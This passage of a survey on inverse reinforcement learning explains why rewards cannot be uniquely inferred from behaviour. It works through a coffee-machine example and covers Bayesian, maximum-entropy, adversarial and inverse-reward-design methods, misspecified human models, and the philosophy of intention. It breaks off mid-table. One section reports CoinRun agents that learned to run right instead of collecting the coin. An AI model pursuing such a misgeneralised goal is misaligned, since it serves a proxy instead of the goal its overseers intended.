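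A normal prior corresponds to a penalty on the squares of the weights, and a Laplace prior to a penalty on their absolute values. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's selection rule gives the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's whole policy.

Another prior is designed for adventure games, in which a player looks for treasure and avoids guards. In these games, situations that differ in one detail often have related rewards. For example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure. The prior uses knowledge about games that the player's moves alone might not reveal.

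In their simulations, which had 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. The researchers had drawn the true rewards from normal distributions, so they knew what a sensible prior would look like. Someone studying a real buyer has to get the prior from elsewhere.

One good source of assumptions is data about other people. Suppose a learner has tested many buyers at silent machines and found that their weights on noise average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, while their weights on coffee average 3, with a standard deviation of 1. If the weights are independent and normal, a new buyer whose two weights total 3 probably has a weight of about 3 on coffee and 0 ± 0.3 on noise. This inference is reasonable for someone picked at random from the same population. It would be wrong for the sound engineer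 who collects recordings of old machines, and no number of purchases by the engineer would correct it.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, given a distribution over rewards, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward. If each weight can lie anywhere between −10 and 10 and the two add up to 3, the weight on noise is equally likely to be any number from −7 to 10, with an average of 1.5. A machine that makes only noise is then worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 on average, so a robot shopping for the buyer should buy it, even though there is a 47% chance that the purchase makes the buyer worse off.

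### What the entropy principle settles

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note that many rewards can explain the same policy, and that many policies can produce the same average amount of every feature. Their method resolves the second ambiguity.

Suppose the coffee machine has two identical buttons, and the learner knows only that the buyer gets 0.88 cups a morning. The buyer may always use the left button, always use the right one, or alternate. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the learner chooses the most evenly spread behaviour that matches the known averages, which here means pressing each button on 44% of mornings. Any other split would imply that the buyer prefers one button, which the learner has no evidence for.

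In general, the learner looks for probabilities P(ζ) of whole paths ζ through the environment. It maximises

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to the condition that the average feature totals f(ζ) equal those in the demonstrations. In a deterministic environment, the solution is

P(ζ) = exp(θ₁f₁(ζ) + θ₂f₂(ζ) + …) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each θ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that enforces one of the conditions, and the method interprets it as the reward weight on that feature.

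At the coffee machine, the coffee condition requires an average of 0.88 cups and the noise condition requires an average of 0.88 noises. These conditions are equivalent, so only the sum of their multipliers matters. The entropy principle cannot distinguish the two goals because it measures the spread of the behaviour, and a lover of coffee and a lover of noise behave identically. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the exact weights remains "an ill-posed problem". Like Abbeel and Ng, they guarantee good imitation but do not guarantee the right weights.

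The starting weights then determine the split, as they did with the earlier update rule, but Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. The algorithm's simplest form preserves the ratio between the weights, so weights that start at 0.2 and 0.1 finish at 2 and 1.

They also note that allowing for sampling error in the feature totals amounts to a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which is heavier for features with less certain totals. If the learner is less certain of the total for noise than of the total for coffee, perhaps because its microphone sometimes fails, it assigns all the weight to coffee, so its conclusion about what the buyer wants depends on the quality of its microphone.

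Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips kept out of the training data, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. The average was 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 77.3% for the action-by-action model used in the Bayesian method.

These results are good evidence that the method predicts routes, but not that it correctly infers how much each feature matters to drivers. The features included the miles a route covered on each type of road and in each speed category. If every stretch of road belongs to exactly one type and one speed category, each set of miles adds up to the length of the route. Adding 1 to the reward per mile for every road type and subtracting 1 from the reward per mile for every speed category therefore leaves every route's total reward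 the same, so no amount of taxi-trip data could reveal the change.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The assumptions so far concern the size or number of the weights. Another assumption restricts what the reward can depend on. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a reward that depends only on the state and still works when the transition probabilities change.

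Their method trains two systems against each other. One is a policy that imitates the demonstrator. The other is a classifier that tries to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the policy's, using a score of the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to capture the reward, and the other two terms absorb any potential shaping. The policy improves until the classifier can do no better than guess. Kang shows that at this point the score must equal log π(a | s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probability. A learner could get the same number by counting choices, so training against the classifier adds no information about the reward, and any further progress comes from the restriction to states.

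To see how the restriction helps, take a deterministic environment with a true reward r(s) and soft value V(s). Because log π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), one solution is g = r and h = V. If another solution has g = r + δ and h = V + Δ, subtracting one equation from the other gives

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

for every possible move from s to s′. If two different moves from s lead to x and y, then Δ(x) = Δ(y). Fu and colleagues call such states linked. If chains of links connect all the states, Δ is the same number everywhere and so is δ, which means that g is the true reward plus a constant. The corridor's three states are linked in this way.

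The coffee machine with a noisy cleaning cycle does not meet this condition. After getting the coffee, the buyer can only wait for the noise, and no other state leads to it, so the noise state is not linked to any other. The learner can still shift reward from the noise to the coffee, even though they occur in different states. If the buyer can walk out of earshot instead, the states of hearing the noise and having left become linked. Restricting reward to states therefore helps only where the demonstrator already has a relevant choice.

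*f-IRL* (2020) proves the same guarantee for a method that matches how often the demonstrator visits each state. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a reward must depend only on the state if it gives the right optimal policy under all transition probabilities. This is a reason to look for a state-only reward, but not evidence that the demonstrator has one.

Kang shows that random outcomes cause a further problem. The score contains h(s′), which can differ depending on whether the machine jams or produces a cup of coffee. But the probability that the customer pays does not depend on what happens afterwards, so the score may be unable to match it. Averaging h over the possible outcomes removes this mismatch, but recovering the reward then depends on the general condition for identifying state-only rewards. Kang adds that if training stops before the policy matches the demonstrator,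 the learned reward partly reflects the incomplete training.

In a 2026 experiment by Ngui and colleagues, a suitable structure helped a model use new evidence but did not replace that evidence. When people corrected the robot's arm, none of the four models learned that only the laptop mattered, and not the cup beside it. When people's edits moved the laptop away, one of them, Relational, learned roughly the right feature. In a simpler test, Relational was also the only model to learn consistently from both kinds of correction.

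### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists leave the form of the reward open and fix its level instead, usually by setting the reward of one action in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If that policy always takes the same action, this is the economists' usual rule. If it takes all actions equally often and the average is 0, the rewards in each state add up to 0.

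The choice makes no difference to comparisons between policies in the original environment, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere. Suppose the owner moves the noisy machine to another building. Each morning the buyer can stay at their desk, which is worth 0, or make a trip that costs 1.5 and then decide whether to press. Without discounting, a soft-optimal buyer with a temperature of 1 would behave as follows:

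| Rule | Reward for leaving | Reward for pressing | Value of standing at the machine | Makes the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is worth 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.13 | 65% |
| The two rewards add up to 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.13 | 41% |

Both rows explain the 88% at the old location because, in each, pressing is worth 2 more than leaving. Their predictions for the trip differ because the trip depends on the value of reaching the machine.

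The first rule is reasonable if leaving the machine is much like staying at the desk, but less so if a buyer who leaves without coffee feels disappointed. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that a researcher may reasonably give an outside option an immediate reward of zero, or use separate data in which the rewards are visible. With such data, the researcher could measure the reward instead of assuming it, but would still learn only the total for the coffee, the noise and the coin.

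### Reading a written reward in context

Sometimes the learner knows more than the behaviour, because a designer has written down a reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat this written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as its definition. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

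P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The number β measures how good the designer is at this. The words "in training" matter because the designer may never have thought about other environments.

Suppose an office manager wants a robot to fetch coffee from a noisy machine. The robot has a microphone, so the manager gives it a reward of 3 for hearing the noise. A robot that takes this reward literally will also buy from a machine that makes noise but no coffee. Under the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot infers that a manager who wanted coffee could have written the same reward, because rewarding the noise was enough to get coffee from the only machine in the office. The method reverses the manager's choice, made for convenience, to reward only the noise, but it does not determine how much of the reward belongs to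 coffee and how much to noise.

"Inverse Reward Design" describes an experiment in a grid world where a robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. In one version, two sensors identify the terrain, and they always agree during training. The test map also contains lava, which looks like grass to the first sensor and like the target to the second. The written reward may rely on one sensor, but rewards relying on the other explain the training behaviour equally well. A robot that plans for the worst of these rewards heads for a target on which both sensors agree. Such robots entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

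The robot has to know which situations the designer considered. If it wrongly believed that the manager had also tested it at silent and noise-only machines, it would take the reward for noise as strong evidence that the manager wants noise itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the candidate rewards must include a good approximation to the true reward, and that their simple model of designers' mistakes does not cover systematic errors.

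### A room that people have already arranged

People also leave evidence of their preferences in their surroundings. If a pair of earmuffs hangs beside the coffee machine, someone in the office probably dislikes the noise. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer rewards from a single snapshot of the surroundings. Their algorithm considers all the ways a person could have acted before the robot arrived, and looks for the reward that makes the present state most probable.

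For example, a robot is told to go to a door, and a vase stands in the way. Alice has been walking around the room without breaking the vase, so the algorithm infers that she does not want it broken. In another task, the robot infers from two apples in a basket that it should pick more.

The method still has trouble with effects that occur together. In one test, a toy train is running and one of two batteries is gone. Alice may want the train to run, or she may dislike batteries and have put one in the train to get rid of it. Shah and colleagues call these preferences "nearly indistinguishable", and the algorithm infers some of both. The robot correctly puts the remaining battery in the train, but a robot with the same reward might also throw away batteries that Alice needs for a torch.

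The conclusions depend on what the learner assumes about the past. If the vase stands far from Alice's route, finding it intact is no evidence that she cares about it, and the robot breaks it. When the researchers had the algorithm assume that Alice could have started anywhere, it included routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and the robot left the vase intact. The assumed amount of time Alice has been acting matters too. Two apples suggest that Alice wants apples if she has had a few minutes to gather them, but that she hardly cares if she has had a whole day.

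The inference is reasonable if people could have changed the state and the learner knows how the world would have developed without them. Shah and colleagues had to supply this knowledge and a list of features by hand. They also point out that people want oxygen in the air but did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer this preference. The inference from the earmuffs could also be wrong, because they may belong to a builder who was drilling next door.

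### Keeping every candidate and acting cautiously

A learner does not have to choose one reward. It can keep all the candidates and look for actions that are acceptable under each. Suppose only two candidates remain, a buyer with a weight of 3 on coffee and one with a weight of 3 on noise. Every machine charges one coin:

| Option | Value if the buyer wants coffee | Value if the buyer wants noise | Average | Worst case |
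|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy coffee machine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Silent coffee machine | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Noise-only machine | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Leaving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all four options are available, a robot should use the noisy coffee machine, whichever buyer it shops for. If it can only choose between the silent machine and leaving, a robot that maximises average reward will buy coffee, and one that guards against the worst case will leave. If the buyer wants coffee, as most do, this caution lowers their reward by 2.

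Averaging over the candidates requires a prior. Worst-case planning needs no probabilities, but its result depends on which candidates are in the set. For example, adding the buyer with weights of −7 and 10 would lower the worst case at the silent machine to −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would stay away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

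A cautious robot also needs a point of comparison. In the table, leaving counts as 0 for both buyers. If the robot instead measures everything relative to buying from the silent machine, leaving is worth −2 to the coffee lover and 1 to the noise lover. The worst case for leaving is then −2, while buying is worth 0 by definition, so the cautious robot buys, even though only the default has changed. A sensible default is one that people already know to be safe, and that knowledge again has to come from outside the demonstrations.

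Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied a similar idea to the game in which agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. They first trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. Their algorithm, called ACE, then examined images from 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any rewards there. It produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels:

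| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random angles | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose between the candidates | 71.7% |

The standard agent's small lead over the first agent may only reflect its skill at avoiding obstacles. The average worked fairly well because the two goals are compatible, so an agent can often get the coin and then continue to the right. The average would be less useful for choosing between a silent machine and a noise-only one, which have the same average value in the earlier table.

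The last step needed only one bit of information, which the training levels could not provide. The algorithm presented two images, each showing success under one candidate goal, and a person picked the one with the right goal. This choice would not have helped if neither candidate had been the true goal, for example if the designers had wanted the agent to touch the wall. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it arrived at these two candidates out of the many that fit the training levels.

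## When the demonstrator's beliefs and rationality are unknown

Besides the previous section's assumptions about the reward, the learner has assumed that the buyer knows what the machine does and usually chooses what they value more. If either assumption is wrong, the learner may infer the wrong reward.

### What the buyer expects

Suppose someone orders coffee through an app from another floor, and a colleague brings it to them. The person ordering does not know that the machine makes a noise. They believe ordering is worth w_c − 1, so if they order on 88% of mornings, w_c = 3. Their choices contain no information about w_n, because until they find out about the noise, they will order equally often whether they would be horrified or amused to learn that each cup disturbs the people beside the machine.

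More generally, a buyer who expects the noise with probability q has

w_c + qw_n = 3

In this equation, q is how often the buyer expects the machine to make a noise, which may differ from how often it does. If q = 0, the noise played no part in the decision. The buyer neither aimed at it nor accepted it as a drawback, because an agent has to foresee an effect to do either.

A change in belief can separate the two weights just as a change to the machine can. If the buyer finds out about the noise and then orders on only 73% of mornings, with the machine unchanged, the log-odds fall from 2 to 1, which gives w_n = −1. If a mechanic silences the machine and the buyer doesn't notice, the buyer will keep ordering as often as before. A learner that assumes the buyer noticed will wrongly infer that the buyer doesn't care about the noise.

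A learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator knew of. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, which found that mistakes about the demonstrator's options can have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

### Inferring beliefs and wants together

A learner that does not know the buyer's beliefs can try to infer them along with the reward. Psychologists who model how people read each other's minds do this with Bayes' rule. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula that, for an observer who can see the state of the world, simplifies to

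P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) P(b₀ | s₀) × Π P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, goal) P(bₜ | sₜ)

Here bₜ is what the person believes at time t, and the product runs over all time steps. Each action is evidence for the combinations of goal and belief that made it likely, and the last factor describes how the person's beliefs change in response to their surroundings.

A buyer who knows about the noise and is indifferent to it (weights of 3 and 0) presses on 88% of mornings, and so does one who hates the noise but thinks the machine is silent (weights of 3 and −3). Observing their actions therefore doesn't change the relative probability of the two explanations. But if the buyer stood next to the machine yesterday while it was running, they probably no longer think it is silent. The learner can therefore use what the buyer has seen and heard to decide between the explanations, provided it has the right model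 of how the buyer forms beliefs. The paper avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly.

Without such evidence, the problem has too many unknowns, so the learner has to make some assumptions in advance. In the earlier example with 5 states and 3 actions, the policy already left five numbers undetermined. Unknown beliefs about the transitions add another 60, because each of the 15 state-action pairs has four independent probabilities.

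Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The researcher can then estimate those probabilities from data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that many machine learning methods implicitly make the same assumption. These methods use recorded transitions instead of estimating the transition probabilities, and so assume that the demonstrator expected each outcome about as often as it occurred.

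The alternative is to fix the reward and infer the beliefs. The survey's example is a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues. They assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and that the server's beliefs have a simple mathematical form. They then use the server's choices of direction to infer how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. They attribute the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs, but this conclusion depends on the assumed reward. A player who also wanted to save energy might serve the same way with accurate beliefs.

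#### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) combine the two approaches. They first observe a person doing tasks whose rewards are known, and infer how the person thinks the world works. They then hold these beliefs fixed and infer what the person wants in new tasks. The method assumes that the person is soft-optimal given their beliefs, and that the beliefs stay the same throughout. In principle it could start from tasks with unknown rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

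Even a known reward is not enough if there is only one task. If someone is trying to reach a door, any action makes sense on the assumption that they think every action leads straight to the door. Reddy and colleagues deal with this by using several tasks, since one set of beliefs then has to explain behaviour aimed at different targets. They also try limiting the possible beliefs to confusions between real actions:

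believed P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a), summing over all actions b

The number f(b | s, a) is the probability that a person who takes action a in state s intends the effect that action b actually has. For example, someone may push a lever left because they mistakenly think this does what pushing it right does.

In a simulated grid task, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of demonstrators with false beliefs, because it assumed that they knew the real transition probabilities. When it used the separately learned beliefs instead, it recovered the rewards accurately. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

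Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then built an assistant that inferred where the player wanted to go and chose the thruster that would actually take them there. With its help, the players crashed less and landed successfully more often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

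This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not necessarily that the players held them. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know how the world works but lack the mental capacity to plan with that knowledge, and so use a simplified version of it. The difference matters for deciding what a person foresaw, because a player who knows that the craft will fall quickly but can't react in time foresees a crash that would surprise a player who underestimates gravity.

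At the coffee machine, the learner could measure the buyer's belief by offering a prize for correctly predicting whether the next cup will come with a noise. The learner would then know q and therefore the right equation, but would still have only one equation for two weights.

### Opposite rewards from the same behaviour

Beliefs are only part of what connects a reward to behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, group everything else about a person's decision-making, including biases and mistakes, into a planner. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy p(R). Someone who observes a policy π has to find a pair that satisfies

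p(R) = π

If the planner is unknown, any reward is compatible with the policy π, because the planner could ignore the reward and always return π.

A more interesting planner reliably does the opposite of what serves the agent. Suppose a buyer chooses worse actions more often, with probabilities that rise exponentially as the value falls. If they press on 88% of mornings, the value of pressing must be −2 instead of 2:

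w_c + w_n − 1 = −2, so w_c + w_n = −1

This buyer dislikes the combination of coffee and noise, and pays for it almost every morning.

The coin still counts as a loss in the calculation. Mindermann and Armstrong's general construction reverses the entire reward, including the coin. For any planner p, they define the reversed planner −p as the planner that, given R, acts as p would given −R. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R).

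They emphasise that observing the agent in more environments does not remove this ambiguity. Take the buyer with weights of 2 on coffee and 1 on noise:

| | Ordinary buyer | Reversed buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on coffee | 2 | −2 |
| Weight on noise | 1 | −1 |
| Reward for losing a coin | −1 | 1 |
| Presses at the noisy machine | 88% | 88% |
| Presses at the silent machine | 73% | 73% |
| Presses at the noisy machine if it costs 2 coins | 73% | 73% |

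Silencing the machine reveals how strongly the buyer feels about the noise, but not whether they like or dislike it. Data from many people would not help either, because every one of those people could have a reversed planner.

#### How much this ignorance can cost

A policy's regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to a robot that acts on someone's behalf. If every reward is possible, then whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the maximum for any policy and reward. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a no-free-lunch result, because no strategy does well without assumptions.

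Comparing a reward R with its reverse, −R, shows why. The best policy for −R is the worst for R, so a policy's regret under R plus its regret under −R equals the gap between the best and worst policies. At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half the gap. If a cup from the machine may be worth 2 or −2 to the buyer, a robot that always buys may lose 2, and so may one that never buys. A robot that buys half the time loses 1 in either case, and it cannot guarantee a smaller loss without knowing more about the buyer.

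#### Why simple explanations do not help

The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They show that favoring simple explanations does not identify the right pair.

Any pair that explains the policy can also generate it, so a pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

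- The person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes, and thinks only about the next action.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the worst immediate reward.

A program for any of these needs only the policy and a few extra lines. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as the true one, because it adds only two minus signs.

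These results require a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any chosen pair a very short program. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include detailed facts about human biases. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would still not distinguish the true reward from its reverse.

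### What we can assume about people

Mindermann and Armstrong, like most people, do not take the reversed buyer seriously. They note that humans often agree about what another person wants and when that person is being irrational, and they infer that we share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set that would let a learner infer the rest.

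A weak assumption can sometimes be enough to identify the planner. Suppose we know only that the buyer dislikes losing money and that their planner is either soft-optimal or its reverse. If the price rises from 1 coin to 2, a soft-optimal buyer presses less often, on 73% of mornings, while a reversed buyer presses more often, on 95%. The learner can therefore tell which planner the buyer has from how they respond to the price rise, and can then work out the signs of the other weights at machines that separate those weights. We have good reasons to believe that most people dislike losing money, including what they tell us and how we feel ourselves.

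Choosing between planners that are all plausible is harder. A person who buys coffee every day while trying to give it up may have a strong preference for coffee or poor self-control, and a learner needs fairly detailed knowledge of psychology to tell which. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, mention a 2019 attempt by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues to learn people's biases from their behaviour in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

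### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. Suppose the buyer is soft-optimal on nine mornings out of ten and decides at random on the tenth, and the learner does not know about these lapses:

| Presses | Inferred value of pressing | True value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
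| 73% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 94% | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The lapses are equally frequent in every row, but they cause a much larger error when the choice is nearly certain, because a few mistakes then change the log-odds a lot.

Hong and colleagues study the question more generally. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in each state is

Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π̂(a | s)], summing over all actions

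Here π is the demonstrator's actual policy and π̂ is the policy the model predicts for the same reward. The divergence is zero if the two policies agree. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the true and inferred weights.

Hong and colleagues first prove a discouraging result for actions that can take a continuous range of values. For any data and any model of the demonstrator, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model as little as we like, but for whom the error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible error. Their proof uses a demonstrator who is strangely attracted to exactly the actions in the data, such as turning a steering wheel by precisely 12.7 degrees. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

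Their second result is more hopeful. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward weights, which means that it curves downwards everywhere at some minimum rate c. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a weight rises must not become more likely again as the weight rises further. On average over possible datasets, the error then satisfies

squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

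A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error, but the guarantee is weak if c is small. For a soft-optimal buyer who presses with probability p, c can't exceed p(1 − p), so 2/c is at least about 19 when p is 88% and about 200 when p is 99%. Even the buyer with random lapses does not meet the condition, because they have at least a 5% chance of taking any action, however bad it is.

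Hong and colleagues also tested how errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator affect the reward it infers. In three grid tasks, simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game. The researchers then trained a policy to imitate 10 human players and gave the learner a series of models increasingly close to that policy. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model improved, and small errors in the model never caused very large errors in the reward.

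But in each task the learner had to infer only one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. The tests therefore show that a somewhat inaccurate model can be good enough when most of the reward is specified in advance.

#### Which errors a model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They measure errors by how differently two rewards rank policies, on the same scale from 0 to 1 that they use for changes of environment. They object to using the distance between the rewards. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for coffee are very close but favour opposite choices, while rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart but rank all policies in the same order if nothing else matters.

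Suppose the demonstrator's true reward is R. The learner's model says that the demonstrator will follow the policy f(R), but the demonstrator actually follows g(R). The learner observes g(R) and looks for a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call the model ε-robust to this mistake if every such R′ is within ε of R. They also require that the error would be at most ε if the model were correct.

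In their longer paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate determine exactly which mistakes the standard models tolerate if ε is zero:

| Learner's model | What it has to get right | Demonstrators for whom it works |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of all policies | Boltzmann-rational with any temperature |
| Boltzmann-rational | The best policies | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
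| Maximum causal entropy | The ranking of all policies | The same model with any temperature |
| Perfect optimality | The best policies | Only the kind of perfect optimiser it assumes |

The second row covers the buyer with random lapses. A learner that ignores the lapses misjudges how much the coffee is worth but is right about whether to buy it.

None of these models is robust to a mistake about the transition probabilities the demonstrator has in mind or, if actions affect where the agent goes next, about the demonstrator's discount factor. The customer described earlier has rewards of −11 for coffee and 189 for a jam, so paying is worth 9 to them if the machine jams one time in ten but −9 if it jams one time in a hundred. If it really jams one time in a hundred but the customer thinks it jams one time in ten, they will keep paying. A learner that assumes the customer knows the true rate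 will infer that paying is worth 9, and a robot that relies on this inference will keep buying for a customer who would stop if they knew the true rate.

#### Why the conclusions differ

Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward, because they regard ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases, and they measure error by the worst reward that fits the data. Their results about false beliefs follow from that ambiguity. The learner can infer that the customer wants jams only because it allows separate rewards for coffee and jams, which it cannot tell apart from behaviour at one machine. If it knew that a jam was worth 0, it would infer a reward of about 9.1 for coffee when the true reward was 10. This error is small, as Hong and colleagues' experiments would suggest.

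Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who simulated many biases from the psychological literature. A wrong model of the demonstrator could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. This supports trying to build better models of people, though it does not guarantee that a nearly correct model will give a nearly correct reward.

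Hong and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to coffee and noise. The probability of pressing stays the same when the learner moves weight from one effect to the other, so its logarithm does not curve in that direction and no positive c exists.

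## From reward to intention: ends, means and foreseen side effects

Suppose the learner knows a regular customer's reward function exactly. The customer gets 3 for the coffee, 0.5 for the noise and −1 for losing a coin. Pressing the button has no reward of its own. She is a perfect optimiser, knows what the machine does and presses it every morning.

The learner still has not identified what she intends. She intends to press the button because that is how she gets coffee, even though pressing it is worth nothing in itself. The noise is worth something to her, but she would buy the coffee without it and may never have thought of it as a reason to come. A list of the effects with positive weights would therefore leave out the button press, which she intends, and include the noise, which she may not.

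Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, gives a similar example. A woman is considering asking her supervisor for a day off to watch her son march in a parade. She expects the request to distract the supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, which she would also like. The distraction may still be only a "happy side effect", because she would be asking in order to see the parade. Rozeboom concludes that an agent can both expect and desire an effect without it being her end.

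Reward leaves this out because it describes how agents choose between whole packages of effects. The customer presses because 3 + 0.5 − 1 is more than 0, and all the terms count in the same way. Roughley's *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* gives the example of Gill, who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks a hangover. She chooses the whole package, but she aims only at getting drunk and accepts the risk of a hangover. Roughley adds that people can also welcome an effect they don't aim at, as the customer may welcome the noise.

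Intentions also have to be consistent with each other, while wants do not. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one. Wanting both is reasonable, but intending both would be irrational. Like wants, a reward function can give high weights to two incompatible outcomes.

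### One action under several descriptions

The modern debate about intention began with Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). She argued that an action is intentional only under some of its descriptions. In her best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. Moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people inside are four descriptions of one action.

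Anscombe identifies which descriptions matter by asking "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. The man moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she saw no sharp distinction between answering "Why are you doing B?" with "I am doing A" and answering it with "I am going to do A". If the man did not know that the water was poisonous, the question does not apply to the poisoning. If he knew but was only doing his usual job for his usual pay, he foresaw the poisoning but, by Anscombe's criteria, did not poison anyone intentionally.

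Anscombe's pump also clicks. The clicking is normally incidental, but if the man starts pumping in time to a tune because he enjoys the rhythm, he makes the rhythm intentionally. The coffee customer's noise could likewise become intentional without an observer seeing any difference at the machine.

### Two bombers and three tests

The distinction between intended and foreseen effects is especially important in ethics, where it underlies the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under the doctrine, causing a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end is sometimes permissible, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The good must also be great enough to justify the harm, so a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones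 with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor does not intend the death. McMahan (2009) writes that most moral philosophers once agreed that intentions can affect whether an action is permissible, but that this consensus had dissolved over the previous four decades.

Bratman's 1987 book, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, gives the standard example, which involves two bombers. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the enemy population and help to end the war. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that this will also kill the children in the school next door, and he has worried about it a great deal.

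Both bombers may hate the children's deaths equally, so the same reward function, with a large negative weight on those deaths, can describe them both. They differ in how they expect to win, because only Terror Bomber's plan relies on the deaths to bring about victory.

Bratman identifies three roles that an intention plays in a person's later thought and action, and uses them to tell the bombers apart:

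| Role of an intention | Terror Bomber | Strategic Bomber |
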